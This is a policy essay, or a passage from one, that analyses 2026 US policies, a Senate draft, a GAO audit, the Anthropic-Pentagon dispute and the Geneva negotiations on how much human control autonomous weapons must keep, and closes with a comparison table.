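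The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. It may have finished a revision without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. If so, Congress probably knows, because the law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days.

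The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The memorandum, which gives some idea of the direction, requires AI systems to obey the law and to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This standard is weak for a weapon, though it would be sensible for a system that sorts documents. An officer could meet the standard by watching an attack go wrong and correcting the software before the next one.

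The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but the obligations it lists in that passage are to avoid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and to protect Americans' civil liberties. It mentions harm to civilians in war only in its introduction, as something AI can help reduce. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. The people who order the attacks would therefore also judge whether control had been adequate.

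### The Senate's draft rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter wording on 10 June, five days after the memorandum, in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added conditions that partly define it. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or stop it. Manual control must remain possible if something fails. The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

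The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so that only Congress could change it. A department can rewrite its own directive, and a president can order it to do so within 90 days. Biden's strike rules show how quickly a policy can disappear when it depends on who is president.

One provision would set up a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Depending on what the Pentagon counts as a near miss, the record could supply some of the evidence on averted mistakes that is missing from the history of drones. If a weapon selects a bus and an operator stops it, a useful record would include the event, how long the operator had to act and why they stopped it. If the Pentagon recorded only technical malfunctions, researchers would still not know how often people catch mistakes.

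The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It also gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The draft's firmest restriction is on nuclear weapons. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, so a person would have to decide, but it would not stop AI from helping to choose the targets.

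A committee draft has no legal force until both houses of Congress agree on a final bill and the president signs it. In October, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted that one of the committee's proposals, a new command for robotic weapons, appeared only in the Senate's version and might not survive.

### A command for autonomous warfare

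The Pentagon has its own plan for such a command. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, an office to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by 1 October 2027. The next day the Army's acting secretary ordered faster work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, aiming to field them by the 2028 budget year. In October the command was still a concept, according to the National Law Review. On 2 December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set deadlines for working out the details.

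The plan makes no promise about human control, but it will affect how much the existing promises mean in practice. In a letter that MeriTalk quotes, the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Evidence from combat is a good reason to reject a drone that works only in a demonstration, but the effect on human control depends largely on how performance is measured. Suppose one drone hits 90 targets in a week and another hits 60 because its operators pause to check doubtful ones. If nobody counts the mistakes, the first drone looks better and the second loses its funding.

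### Whether developers follow the guidelines

Official assurances of human control depend on people carrying them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, the GAO surveyed one official from each project about six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo. The tenets call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things.

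Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations, though a team that looks for risks should find some.

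Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. The tenets are guidelines, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the 2021 document, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". A project that departs from the tenets therefore does not necessarily violate Directive 3000.09.

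The finding about staff is firmer because it doesn't depend on a sample. The Pentagon division that helps teach people about the guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. There were more than 300 projects, or over 100 for each person. The GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to define the oversight office's duties more clearly and address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

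Hegseth had already said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This position is coherent if a rival's lead in military AI would lead to more deaths than American mistakes would. But it means that the people responsible for reviewing a weapon have little reason to expect his support when the review would delay it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

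Companies that supply AI can also try to set limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides tools for the Pentagon's classified networks. It fell out with the Pentagon over what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons". According to NDTV, the company insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

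The government argues that officials who answer to voters, rather than a supplier, should decide on lawful uses of AI, and that soldiers need to know their tools will work in a crisis. In his June memorandum, President Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that observers largely saw the memorandum as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

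A company that knows how its model fails may be right to refuse a use for which it thinks the model is unfit, just as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an engine for a helicopter. But a private company has no democratic mandate to decide how a country defends itself, and people could die if a system stopped working in the middle of a battle. The dispute would be easier to resolve if it were only about the terms of sale, but the memorandum also treats a supplier's technical ability to interfere as a danger in itself.

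At least for now, the two positions differ less in practice than the quarrel suggests, because the Pentagon also claims that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The difference would grow if the Pentagon put the April doctrine's vision into practice, because Anthropic's condition would then rule out a use the Pentagon wanted.

Even so, a refusal by one company may not prevent much. The memorandum directs agencies to obtain advanced models from several suppliers, so a competitor could take over the work, just as another crew can carry out a strike that the first crew declined. Anthropic's objection is based partly on the models' reliability, which may improve. Its condition, as reported, would also permit a person to make the final decision from a list that software has compiled, with little time to examine it.

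### Negotiations in Geneva

According to Wood, the campaigner Richard Moyes of the British organization Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called for such control over each individual attack. He did not explain in detail what would make it meaningful. UN experts in Geneva now use "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. The new wording combines the campaigners' "control" with the "judgment" of the American directive and, like the directive, leaves open what counts as "appropriate".

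The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding agreement that bans autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and that restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, calls for new law to ensure human control over force. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he has called "morally repugnant".

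A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to apply than a standard of meaningful control, because nobody would have to judge how attentive an operator was. But a Reaper crew could still kill the same people, and so could an army that approved a list of names from software every few seconds.

Most governments say they want rules. In October 2026, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 states (about 84 percent of the UN's members) supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the resolution cannot compel any state to negotiate, and an "instrument" does not have to be a treaty.

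A month later the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for five days. The convention restricts particular kinds of weapons, and states have discussed autonomous weapons under it for more than ten years. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 of its 128 member states pushed for a legally binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposing binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could block a proposal. Russian objections over procedure also forced several meetings to be cancelled.

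On 21 November, the states agreed that a group of government experts would draw up an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Human Rights Watch accused the states of putting off the problem.

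The agreement does not yet protect anyone in an attack. It commits states to work on a text, and the consensus rule gives the most reluctant governments a great deal of influence over what it says. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without a veto, but countries that opposed it could decline to join.

A legally binding text could also be weak. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) recall in *Meaningful Human Command* that China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but with criteria so technically and logically implausible that it is hard to see what the ban would have covered. A government gives up nothing by supporting a ban on weapons that nobody intends to build. Whether a text covers weapons that armies want will therefore matter more than whether it is binding.

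### The case for control before launch

Some writers think that requiring a person at the moment of attack misunderstands what control is. According to a 2018 essay on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not represent the ICRC's position, software is itself a means of human control because people write the instructions that determine when an autonomous weapon attacks and how it reacts to its surroundings. The choice is therefore between a human decision during the attack and a procedure people set earlier. On this view, control is meaningful if the whole operation follows the commander's intentions and the law, and that may or may not require anyone in or on the loop.

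Wood reaches a similar conclusion about weapons that nobody can stop after launch. He thinks such a weapon is still under meaningful human control if a commander sets limits beforehand and ties each launch to a specific human decision. He objects to definitions that require a person to oversee every attack as it happens, calling them "bans in disguise" because no fully autonomous weapon could satisfy them.

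Wood illustrates the point by imagining an office thermostat that he can set only in the morning. A colleague with a medical condition is due to visit. The thermostat adjusts to suit Wood, who is wearing a thick sweater, and the room becomes too cold for the colleague. Wood argues that the thermostat was under his control all along, and that the fault was his because he should have thought of the visitor.

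Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They take the idea from mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and how much risk is acceptable, and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. They think supervising every action of a machine amounts to micromanagement, which will become less workable as one soldier directs more robots.

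The record of drones supports part of this argument. Strikes in Pakistan became safer mainly because of what superiors demanded beforehand, while Patriot crews with a last-minute veto often had little chance to use it well. A rule that covers only the final seconds would miss the decisions that matter most. Limits set before launch can also prevent more harm than a tired operator can. A weapon that can attack only ships, for ten minutes, in an area with no civilian traffic, may be less dangerous than a drone whose pilot is working from poor intelligence.

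But earlier control cannot respond to what nobody foresaw. Suppose the colleague in Wood's example arrives unannounced. The thermostat still makes the room too cold, even though Wood has not forgotten anything, and by assumption he is not there to notice and cannot change the setting. An autonomous weapon creates the same problem when a school bus turns into the street after launch. The laws of war require attackers to cancel an attack if circumstances change like this. The essay on the Red Cross blog accepts this duty and suggests that an autonomous weapon may sometimes be able to fulfil it. But if the weapon cannot recognize the bus and nobody is watching, no one can cancel the attack.

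A commander's judgment before launch becomes less reliable the longer a drone searches for a target. Suppose a street is empty when the drone takes off, and there is a 5 percent chance that a civilian enters it in any ten-minute period. The chance that a civilian has entered is 5 percent if the drone strikes after ten minutes and about 46 percent if it strikes after two hours, even though the commander took the same care before launch. A strict time limit can therefore replace some live supervision, unlike a vague promise of "appropriate" judgment.

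The analogy with mission command has a similar weakness. An officer can leave decisions to a lieutenant because the lieutenant understands the purpose of the order and can see when following it would defeat that purpose. If the order is to destroy a building full of fighters and the lieutenant finds children inside, the lieutenant should recognize the exception without a written rule about children. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. A commander who relies on a machine's judgment in this way needs evidence that it can recognize such exceptions.

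Human control is also harder to assure when a weapon continues to learn. A reader of the Red Cross essay asked how programmers could still be in control once a weapon had learned something they had not anticipated. The essay's author replied that developers would have to restrict what the weapon could learn and verify that its behaviour stayed within those limits. But he left open whether lawyers would need to review the weapon again each time it learned something important.

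Wood also assumes that the people who use the weapon act in good faith, because otherwise no rule would matter. That assumption is fair for asking whether control is possible without live supervision, but less suitable for deciding which assurances to accept from governments. A Russian commander who programmed drones to attack anything that moved inside a "red zone" near Kherson would clearly be in control, because he would have specified the targets and the area in advance, but his control would protect nobody.

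The Red Cross essay treats separately the worry that governments will go to war more readily if they can keep their own soldiers out of danger. Its author suggests that if this worry is justified, states could require a minimum of human involvement for that reason alone. The drone campaigns give little support to this remedy, because drones already keep the pilot safe while a person fires every weapon. Requiring a person to take part therefore does not restore the political risk of endangering a crew.

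### The assurances side by side

The table includes proposals as well as policies in force.

| Assurance | Decision a person must make | Information, time and power to refuse | Who checks | Limit on how often force is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon statement, 2026 | "Critical operational decisions", undefined | Not mentioned | Nobody named | None |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | No fixed decision; design must allow "appropriate" judgment | Training, clear displays and off switches; no minimum time or protection for refusal | Senior officials, with exemptions and waivers; reports to Congress | None |
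| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Starting an action now; possibly only monitoring it in future | Warns against relying too much on AI | Commanders; text not public | None reported; expects a faster tempo |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | None specific to attacks | Ability to monitor and correct a system | Mainly the chain of command | None |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Nuclear launch; otherwise "appropriate" judgment | Supervision, monitoring data and a way to stop the weapon | Pentagon testers; a record of failures and near misses | None; urges wider use |
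| Anthropic's condition | The final decision to use force | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| Red Cross proposal | Depends on the restrictions states adopt | Bans unpredictable weapons and those that target people | States, under a binding agreement | Only for the banned weapons |
| Geneva agreement, November 2026 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
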